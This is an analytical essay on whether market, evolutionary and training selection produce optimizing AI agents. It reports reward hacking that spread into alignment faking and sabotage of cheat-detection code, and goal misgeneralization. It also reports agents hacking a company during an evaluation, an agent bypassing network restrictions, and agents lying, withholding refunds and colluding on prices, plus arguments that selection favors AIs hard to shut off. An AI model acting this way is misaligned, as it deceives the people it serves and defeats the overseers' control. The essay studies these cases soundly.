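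Models with random utilities obey this rule only under further assumptions, though the paper says they all do. If a model has firm views about A and B but is very unsure about C, it could follow one ranking and still choose A over B 92 percent of the time, B over C 63 percent and A over C only 74 percent. Violations therefore count more against the simplest versions of the single-ranking hypothesis than against the hypothesis as a whole. The paper proposes instead that a model draws on several rankings.

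Varying choices need not be irrational. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that a person's choices may vary because they have a fixed ranking but make occasional errors, or because they hold several consistent rankings and use a different one on each occasion. For example, a manager might rank suppliers by price in one meeting and by reliability in the next.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. The answers had large inconsistencies, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Because the models were judging what somebody else would want, these results are weaker evidence about the models' own choices.

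Models' choices look more coherent when they have to answer immediately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied choices that models make with a single token, the unit of text they produce at each step. Transitivity was high, meaning that models that preferred A to B and B to C usually also preferred A to C. The paper also points out that a model's formula for picking a token is identical to a standard economic model of choice. This is true of any language model that uses softmax, however strange its choices, so only the consistency across different questions is evidence of stable preferences. It is still unclear whether that consistency persists when models deliberate before answering.

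*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and four topics, including religions and countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, and at least 89 percent for every model and topic. This is compatible with the evidence for several rankings, since one ranking can predict most choices even if the remaining errors follow a pattern. But behavioral experiments using these rankings showed a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behavior. An optimizer would use its preferences to choose what to do, so this gap matters more for conclusion (d) than the accuracy of the predictions does.

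A language model could make perfectly consistent choices without having been selected for consistency. It first learns to predict text written by people, many of whom have fairly stable preferences, and it could pick up consistent answers from that text. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's consistency before and after reinforcement learning, on choices that the training did not cover.

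## Do the survivors of selection still act like maximizers when conditions change?

The choices a language model makes outside its training raise a problem for every selection argument. Firms, organisms and neural networks survive because of what they did in the conditions that tested them. If two decision rules lead to the same actions in those conditions, they are equally successful there, however much they would differ elsewhere.

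Suppose two manufacturers sell the same product in separate towns and have no overheads. One always adds 50 percent to its unit cost. The other knows how sensitive its customers are to price and uses Robinson's formula to calculate the most profitable price. As long as the elasticity of demand is 3, that price is 1.5 times the unit cost, so the two firms charge the same.

| Condition | Mark-up firm's price | Calculating firm's price |
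|---|---|---|
| Tested: cost $10, elasticity 3 | $15 | $15 |
| Tested: cost $12, elasticity 3 | $18 | $18 |
| Tested: cost $14, elasticity 3 | $21 | $21 |
| New: cost $10, elasticity 2 | $15 | $20 |

If each firm can sell 40,000/p² units at price p under the new conditions, the calculating firm sells 100 units and earns $1,000, while the mark-up firm sells about 178 units and earns $889.

An economist who had watched both firms in the tested conditions would be right that both maximized profit. She could also predict how they would respond to a tax that raised the unit cost to $13, although neither had faced that cost before. But if a competitor closed and customers became less sensitive to price, her prediction for the mark-up firm would be wrong. Economists use the assumption of maximization largely to predict responses to changes like these, so they need to know which kind of change they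 face.

### How an industry responds to change

Winter's 1964 critique of Friedman relies on this difference between actions and rules. A firm's profit depends on what it does at current prices, but the firm keeps the rule behind that action. In his example, a firm that always makes 10 units survives at a price of $20 only because 10 happens to be the right number at that price.

The habits that Nelson and Winter put in place of calculation have the same limitation. Winter quotes the psychologists Bargh and Chartrand, who wrote that behavior becomes automatic when people repeat it often and consistently in the same circumstances. A stable market provides these conditions, so managers may become very good at their usual work but slow to notice when it no longer suits the market.

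An industry can respond correctly to a change even if no firm in it does. In Alchian's example of the travelers, moving the gasoline changed who could continue but not anyone's route. Alchian warned economists not to mistake such a shift for adaptation by individual firms. He compared this mistake to the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who believed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings.

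The mix of firms may take a long time to change. Suppose that under the new conditions the calculating firms earn 10 percent a year on their capital, the mark-up firms earn about 8.9 percent, and both reinvest everything. If the calculating firms start with 1 percent of the industry's capital, they will need about 450 years to reach half. Until then, most of the capital will belong to firms whose rule was best for the old conditions.

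The surviving firms can adjust as a group only if earlier selection has left some variety among them. If calculation costs anything, calculating firms lose ground under the conditions firms have already faced, and strong enough selection would eliminate them before their skill became useful. But if calculation costs only 0.1 percent of capital a year, calculating firms that began with half of the industry's capital would still have about 48 percent after a century. The weak selection that economists find in real markets undermines the claim that survivors maximize, but it also preserves variety that may help an industry adjust.

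Firms that learn do not necessarily cope better when conditions change. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes the "competency trap" that Levinthal and March identified, in which the abilities an organization has learned are especially unsuited to its new circumstances. William Barnett found that exposure to competition improved organizations' performance, but that what they had learned hurt them when conditions changed. He also found that large organizations tended to survive even when they were weak competitors, which he attributed to protective institutional advantages. If those advantages disappeared, the organizations' long survival would be weak evidence of their prospects.

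### What natural selection selects for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* objects from selection *for* a property. His example is a toy containing balls of several sizes, with a different color for each size. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, fit through all the holes and reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls because there is selection for small size. If the green balls were the largest, they would stay at the top.

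In the pricing example, there was selection for charging particular prices at particular costs, such as $15 when the cost was $10. There was selection of both mark-up firms and calculating firms, but how they set their prices made no difference to their success. Someone who knows what a market selected for may therefore still not know which rule a surviving firm uses.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, likewise argued that organisms carry out the particular adaptations they have inherited rather than pursue fitness, or success in leaving descendants, as a general goal. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually the sea, so a hatchling behaves as if it were looking for water. Next to a brightly lit road, the same rule can lead it inland.

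Traits can also be useful in conditions that played no part in their evolution. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of reading, which is highly useful in modern societies but is probably a side effect of older, more general cognitive abilities. But reading would have been hard to predict from the conditions in which those abilities evolved. *The Things We Do* observes that natural selection cannot prepare organisms for future environments and that species normally go extinct.

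### Explaining behavior by the environment

If several rules can produce the same actions, one could try to explain the actions without referring to the rules. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn defended this approach in a 1994 article, which Protevi (2016) summarizes in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. They argued that rational choice theory works best where scarcity severely limits people's choices. An economist can then work out a firm's interests from its position in a competitive market and predict that it will act as if it maximized profit. Replacing the people in the firm would not change the pattern. They thought political parties were more predictable than individual voters for a similar reason. They also cited James Scott's work on peasants who minimize risk because they live on the edge of starvation.

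Satz and Ferejohn accepted that people have beliefs and goals, but they objected to basing a general theory of human psychology on behavior in highly constrained settings. A manager whose firm acts like a profit maximizer under strong competition may act quite differently if the firm acquires a monopoly, because competition explained the earlier behavior.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, defends explanations of why a pattern of behavior is robust, as distinct from why it arose. For example, if a manager in a competitive market abandons a profitable price, he may lose money until he goes back to it or the owners replace him. This gives us a reason to expect the pattern to survive a change of manager, but no reason to expect it to survive without competition, because competition kept the price in place.

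### A network that ignores the coin

The same ambiguity arises in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The layouts varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end worked equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

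Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent remains competent in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's paths through a level, either that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following a policy with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable. This tests behavior, so it does not show that the network searches for ways to reach its goal. A few habits, such as moving right and jumping over obstacles, might produce the same paths.

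A player can also reach the coin by accident, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time. A network that had trained with the coin always on the right got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. The paper suggests even this difference might come from the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

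Networks can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, keys open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

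A trained system may not have a single goal, even a mistaken one. In the CoinRun network, one part chose actions and another predicted reward, and the researchers found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. This makes it harder to treat the network as an optimizer with one objective.

### How rewarded cheating generalizes

Language models train on a much wider range of situations, but similar problems arise. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and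 trying to sabotage code for detecting cheating.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. Since training rewarded cheating in both versions, the reward alone cannot explain the difference. One interpretation is that the first model learned to break rules whenever it was useful, while the second learned to do what its instructions allowed. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers had told the model how to cheat and chose tasks that made cheating possible.

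Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect of context in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), although they trained models on examples instead of rewarding them. Models that learned to insert security flaws into code without telling the user sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, but models trained on flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class did not.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. As with the exploits Turner discussed, this finding does not show whether the agents sought high scores for their own sake.

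### How much variety is enough?

Selection across varied conditions should favor rules that also work in new ones, because a rule that has worked in many situations is less likely to depend on an accidental feature of any one of them.

CoinRun provides some support for this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the network's behavior, and more variety improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread across the rightmost 20 percent of each level. The network then went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where no coin had appeared in training.

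A rough calculation suggests why so little variety can be enough. If 2 percent of levels have randomly placed coins, and a network that ignores those coins still hits 55 percent of them, it loses only 0.9 percent of the total reward. But pursuing the coin loses no reward in the other 98 percent of levels, so training doesn't favor ignoring it, and the small advantage of pursuing it can accumulate over millions of steps.

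A firm may have to pay for flexibility even in years when it does not need it. In the pricing example, calculation costs 0.1 percent of capital every year and adds about 1.1 percent in years when the elasticity is 2. Calculation pays off in the long run only if such years occur more often than about once every eleven years. If they occurred once every five years, a calculating firm would still need about 620 years to become twice as large as a mark-up firm that started at the same size.

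The amount of variety needed also depends on the task. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze games, a network learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been in training. The researchers then trained networks with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the networks kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

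More variety in conditions separates competing rules only if the rules lead to different behavior under those conditions. The manufacturers faced different costs and the CoinRun network faced different layouts, but these differences did not separate the competing rules. In another maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the network could not rely on location but could follow either color or shape. When the researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

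Researchers can often remove such an ambiguity easily once they know about it. Suppose ten features always accompany the reward in a game. If researchers independently remove each feature from 2 percent of levels, about 18 percent of levels will have the reward without at least one of the features. But researchers cannot vary a feature they have not thought of, and some conditions are hard to create in training, such as a model's access to resources that nobody would risk in a test.

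The benefits of training can be narrow. In Anthropic's experiment, safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it worked more independently. More diverse safety training reduced this problem.

Another approach is to let a network learn from the new conditions. *CoinRun* reports that an agent using an algorithm called ACE learned to pursue the coin by continuing to learn, without reward information, in levels where the coin was in new places. This approach requires examples of the new conditions, so it does not help with conditions that nobody has encountered.

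Living things partly solve what the psychologist Henry Plotkin called the "uncertain futures problem" by learning during their lives, and a firm can do the same. When the elasticity falls to 2, the mark-up firm could raise its price by a dollar a month and keep each increase that raised its profit. It would reach the best price of $20 after five increases and reverse the sixth, without calculating an elasticity.

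This works because the firm gets clear results quickly and can survive its mistakes. But a bank that has lent freely through thirty years of rising house prices may fail in the first severe downturn, before it can learn from it.

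## Does competition among developers and deployed agents push AI toward optimizing?

An AI system faces further selection after training, when its developer decides whether to release it and customers decide whether to keep using it. Several writers argue that competition makes these choices favor agents, which are systems that act on their own instead of just answering questions. Some of their arguments concern competition among AI developers, and others concern competition among the agents that businesses use.

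### Economic pressure toward agents

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that a self-improving system would come to express its goals as a utility function and act roughly like the rational agent of economics. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the consistency theorems do not show that a system will be driven to become consistent.

Omohundro's later version avoids part of this objection by locating the motive in the designers. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) uses the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defense system, which fires two $50,000 interceptors at each incoming rocket it targets. If a rocket has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $500,000, so firing is worth the $100,000 if the interceptors work. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is only $5,000 and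 the system should let the rocket land. Designers who want to save both lives and missiles will build a controller that makes these comparisons consistently, which means maximizing expected utility.

An exact calculation is usually impossible. With S possible observations, A possible actions and N steps, a straightforward method needs about N × S^N × A^N operations, or 10^21 when all three numbers are 10. Omohundro expects designers to settle for approximations. As computing power grows, he expects systems to progress from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation, and then toward full rationality.

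The Iron Dome controller meets the definition of an optimizer, but it chooses only among ways to use the missiles it has. Nothing in the example would lead it to acquire more. Omohundro thinks sufficiently powerful rational systems will seek resources and protect themselves, but a market for good missile controllers does not by itself produce systems with such broad goals.

Competition also gives businesses a reason to remove people from decisions. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, points to financial trading, where milliseconds matter, and adds that a profitable agent is much cheaper to copy if it needs little human help. The essayist Gwern develops this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which distinguishes a tool AI that recommends a route, as Google Maps does, from an agent AI that drives the car. If approving a purchase takes 60 seconds and a human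 reviewer needs 54 of them, even an infinitely fast AI would save only 6 seconds, while removing the reviewer would save 54. The reviewer's share of the delay grows as AI gets faster.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which examples to study or which experiments to run. He reasons that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. This holds if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is a mistake, which a business choosing between two actual products cannot assume. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

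### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Agents will vary because companies will give them different goals and restrictions. Developers will reuse successful designs, and rivals will imitate them. Some designs will therefore spread faster than others.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so he expects it to perform better and spread. He also expects selection to favor agents that are hard to switch off, for instance because a business has built its daily operations around them. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

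Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, but he uses the word for any behavior that helps an AI spread at people's expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. This definition is so broad that it is easy to accept the prediction that successful AIs will be selfish, but selfishness in this sense gives much less support to Hendrycks's further prediction that they will seek power.

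AI systems probably meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs also meet them, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce and often choose gentle ones. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, compares AI to domesticated animals and argues that even a ruthless market need not favor selfish AI if people decide which systems to copy. The comparison would fail if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision.

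*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind firms that delegate more decisions to AI. The argument does not require AI systems to be selfish. People currently influence the economy partly because it depends on their work and spending. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumers, who live mostly on wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI replaces most labor, companies will have less reason to serve ordinary people. Firms and workers who expect automation would invest less in human skills, which could speed this up.

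This argument concerns how much authority people give up. A company could leave its managers with little control by handing purchasing, hiring and pricing to a hundred narrow programs, none with a goal beyond its own task. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could therefore happen even if competition does not produce a single optimizer with broad goals.

### The case for bounded services

Eric Drexler described such an economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another might look for weaknesses and a third might estimate costs, while an engineer decides which plan to build. Each service could search intensively within its task. Competition would improve the services, and some of them would help develop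 others.

Drexler did not claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post replies that once developers can build safe and capable systems, others could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questions the economic argument. She distinguishes systems that maximize a consistent utility function from systems that tend to bring about certain results without maximizing one. Businesses may have strong reasons to want the second kind but much weaker reasons to want the first. She also points out that corporations pursue goals and can do things no individual can, so anyone who argues that such systems will inevitably take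 control needs to explain why corporations have not.

Gwern's argument and Drexler's conflict less than they first appear to. An AI purchasing agent might work unsupervised for a week with a fixed budget and a list of approved suppliers. Removing human review makes the agent faster. Letting the agent pursue profit by any available means is a separate decision, and it's much less clear that competition rewards that.

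### How selection works among developers

AI developers differ in how long they test their models and how much freedom they give their agents. But only a few companies build the most capable systems, so they try few combinations of policies. If the company with the best engineers also happens to have the strictest oversight, strict oversight may spread because that company succeeds, whether or not the oversight helps. Similarly, in Winter's account, bad pricing can spread when the firms that use it have good warehouses.

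Companies can copy one another quickly because they can examine a rival's product on the day it comes out, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Careful testing can spread this way as easily as careless testing, so imitation alone does not favor weaker safety.

Failure is harder to define. A bakery that cannot cover its costs closes, but an AI developer can lose money for years if investors expect large profits later. Selection then depends on investors' forecasts, which can keep poorly performing firms alive, as Blume and Easley showed. If investors believe that customers will pay for more autonomous agents, developers that promise such agents will raise money more easily, even if the belief is wrong. With so few companies and such short histories, we cannot yet tell from closures whether careful developers fail more often.

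Most of the pressure therefore works through expectations. Managers relax a rule because they fear falling behind competitors, long before anyone goes out of business. The concrete plants in Backus's study similarly seemed to respond to competition without stronger selection. But managers who fear their competitors can also negotiate with them.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that competition affects what developers are willing to promise, but it isn't good evidence that a company would fail if it kept such a promise.

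The fear of falling behind can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a developer that pauses gains 2 if its rival also pauses and loses 3 if the rival continues. It should pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to pause too. Two developers with identical payoffs could both pause or both continue, depending on what each expects of the other. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) compares the way beliefs about AI could shape its future to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to.

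In September, OpenAI paused training and other work involving tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent got around network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

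OpenAI held back a capable agent because it was hard to control, which shows that competition sometimes leaves a leading company room to delay a release. But OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face in July, so its reasons for caution were unusually visible. It might respond differently to a fault that only its own staff could see, and it is too early to tell whether its rivals will gain from the delay.

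That same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither company promised to slow down alone, which fits the two-developer example. The public appeal also fits, because each company has a reason to pause only if it believes others will too.

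Jedlička criticizes accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out organized opposition. The pauses of 2026 support him, since visible failures led at least one developer to slow down. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice the problem and try to stop it. It argues that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether opposition would be strong enough to succeed.

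### Which agents do users keep?

Customers may not want the agent that pursues its goal hardest. Suppose agent A finishes 95 percent of its tasks, each worth $10 to the business, but exceeds its authority once in every 1,000 tasks, causing $20,000 of damage. Agent B finishes 85 percent and never exceeds its authority. Per task, A earns an average of $9.50 but causes an average of $20 in damage, while B earns $8.50 and causes none. A business that pays for the damage should choose B.

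It might still choose A. If it tests each agent on 200 tasks, A has an 82 percent chance of causing no damage during the test, in which case A will look better. If the damage falls on outsiders who cannot trace it, A is also more profitable in the long run. Hendrycks's prediction about agents with weaker restrictions is therefore most plausible where failures are rare or the damage falls on other people.

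A vendor has more information than any one customer. Over a million tasks, agent A would cause about 1,000 incidents. If customers reported them, the vendor would have enough cases to see the pattern and could then correct the fault in every copy. Selection among bakeries cannot do this, because closing one bakery does not repair the others.

The economist Balázs Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, asks more generally which market equilibria are evolutionarily stable. An equilibrium is stable in this sense if, when the software of a few machines changes slightly, market forces keep these rogue machines from spreading. By this standard, the market in the example keeps agent A from spreading only if its operators pay for the damage and recognize what caused it.

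Users can also favor agents that only seem helpful. Hendrycks points out that when people reward answers they believe to be correct, an AI that knows more than they do may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. This would select for agreeable systems, which may not be reliable or good at achieving difficult goals.

Developers see a demand for agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because their users want it. But a customer who wants an agent to book a flight usually wants it to stop after that.

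### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from competition. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for the same product, election messages for the same candidate and social media posts about the same news story. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. They then trained each model to write messages more like the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

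This setup meets Lewontin's conditions. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for problems such as false claims. The table gives their results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests against the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem measured | Messages with the problem, before | After |
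|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 percent. That increase is about three more misleading posts in every hundred. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. These problems appeared even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

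The results do not show that success required dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no additional customers, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou's comparison with the untrained models also cannot separate the effect of training on winning messages from other effects of further training. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would be a useful control.

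The gains in persuasion were partly real. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The experiment is good evidence that selection by an audience can make models more persuasive and sometimes less honest. It does not show that the models became optimizers, because a collection of habits, such as adding an appealing detail, could produce the same messages.

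### Agents that set prices and run businesses

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set prices. In their main experiments, two agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and results and left notes for itself. The agents set prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how far above that level they went. Fish and colleagues found signs that the agents held back from cutting prices to avoid a price war.

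The demand formula they used shows what is at stake. With a unit cost of $1 and the scale set so that each firm's profit is in dollars per 100 potential customers, the outcomes are approximately:

| Prices of the two firms | Profits |
|---|---|
| $1.47 and $1.47 (competitive) | $22 and $22 |
| $1.93 and $1.93 (best for both together) | $34 and $34 |
| $1.66 and $1.93 (one undercuts the other) | $41 and $20 |

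An agent that maximized only its immediate profit would undercut a rival charging $1.93. If owners across many markets copied the agents that earned the most over a long period, they might favor agents that kept prices high. But if an owner compared an agent only with its direct rival, the undercutter could look better. As with the firms whose biases acted as commitments, an agent's success depends on how rivals respond and which competitors it has to outperform.

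Running a whole business requires an agent to stay on task for much longer. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and had to order stock, set prices and track deliveries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and goods at the end of five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

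At that point, an owner would have had more reason to pay for reliability than for ambition. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year on *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version. Andon Labs reported that the model had lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it did not send and, in a version with several businesses, coordinated prices with competing agents.

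These results fit the fear that capable agents will act dishonestly when it is profitable. But the test's designers had told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so the aggressive goal came from them, not from competition. Researchers could find out which agents a market would keep by letting owners choose between this agent and one with stricter instructions, and making the owners pay for lost customers, broken contracts and fines.
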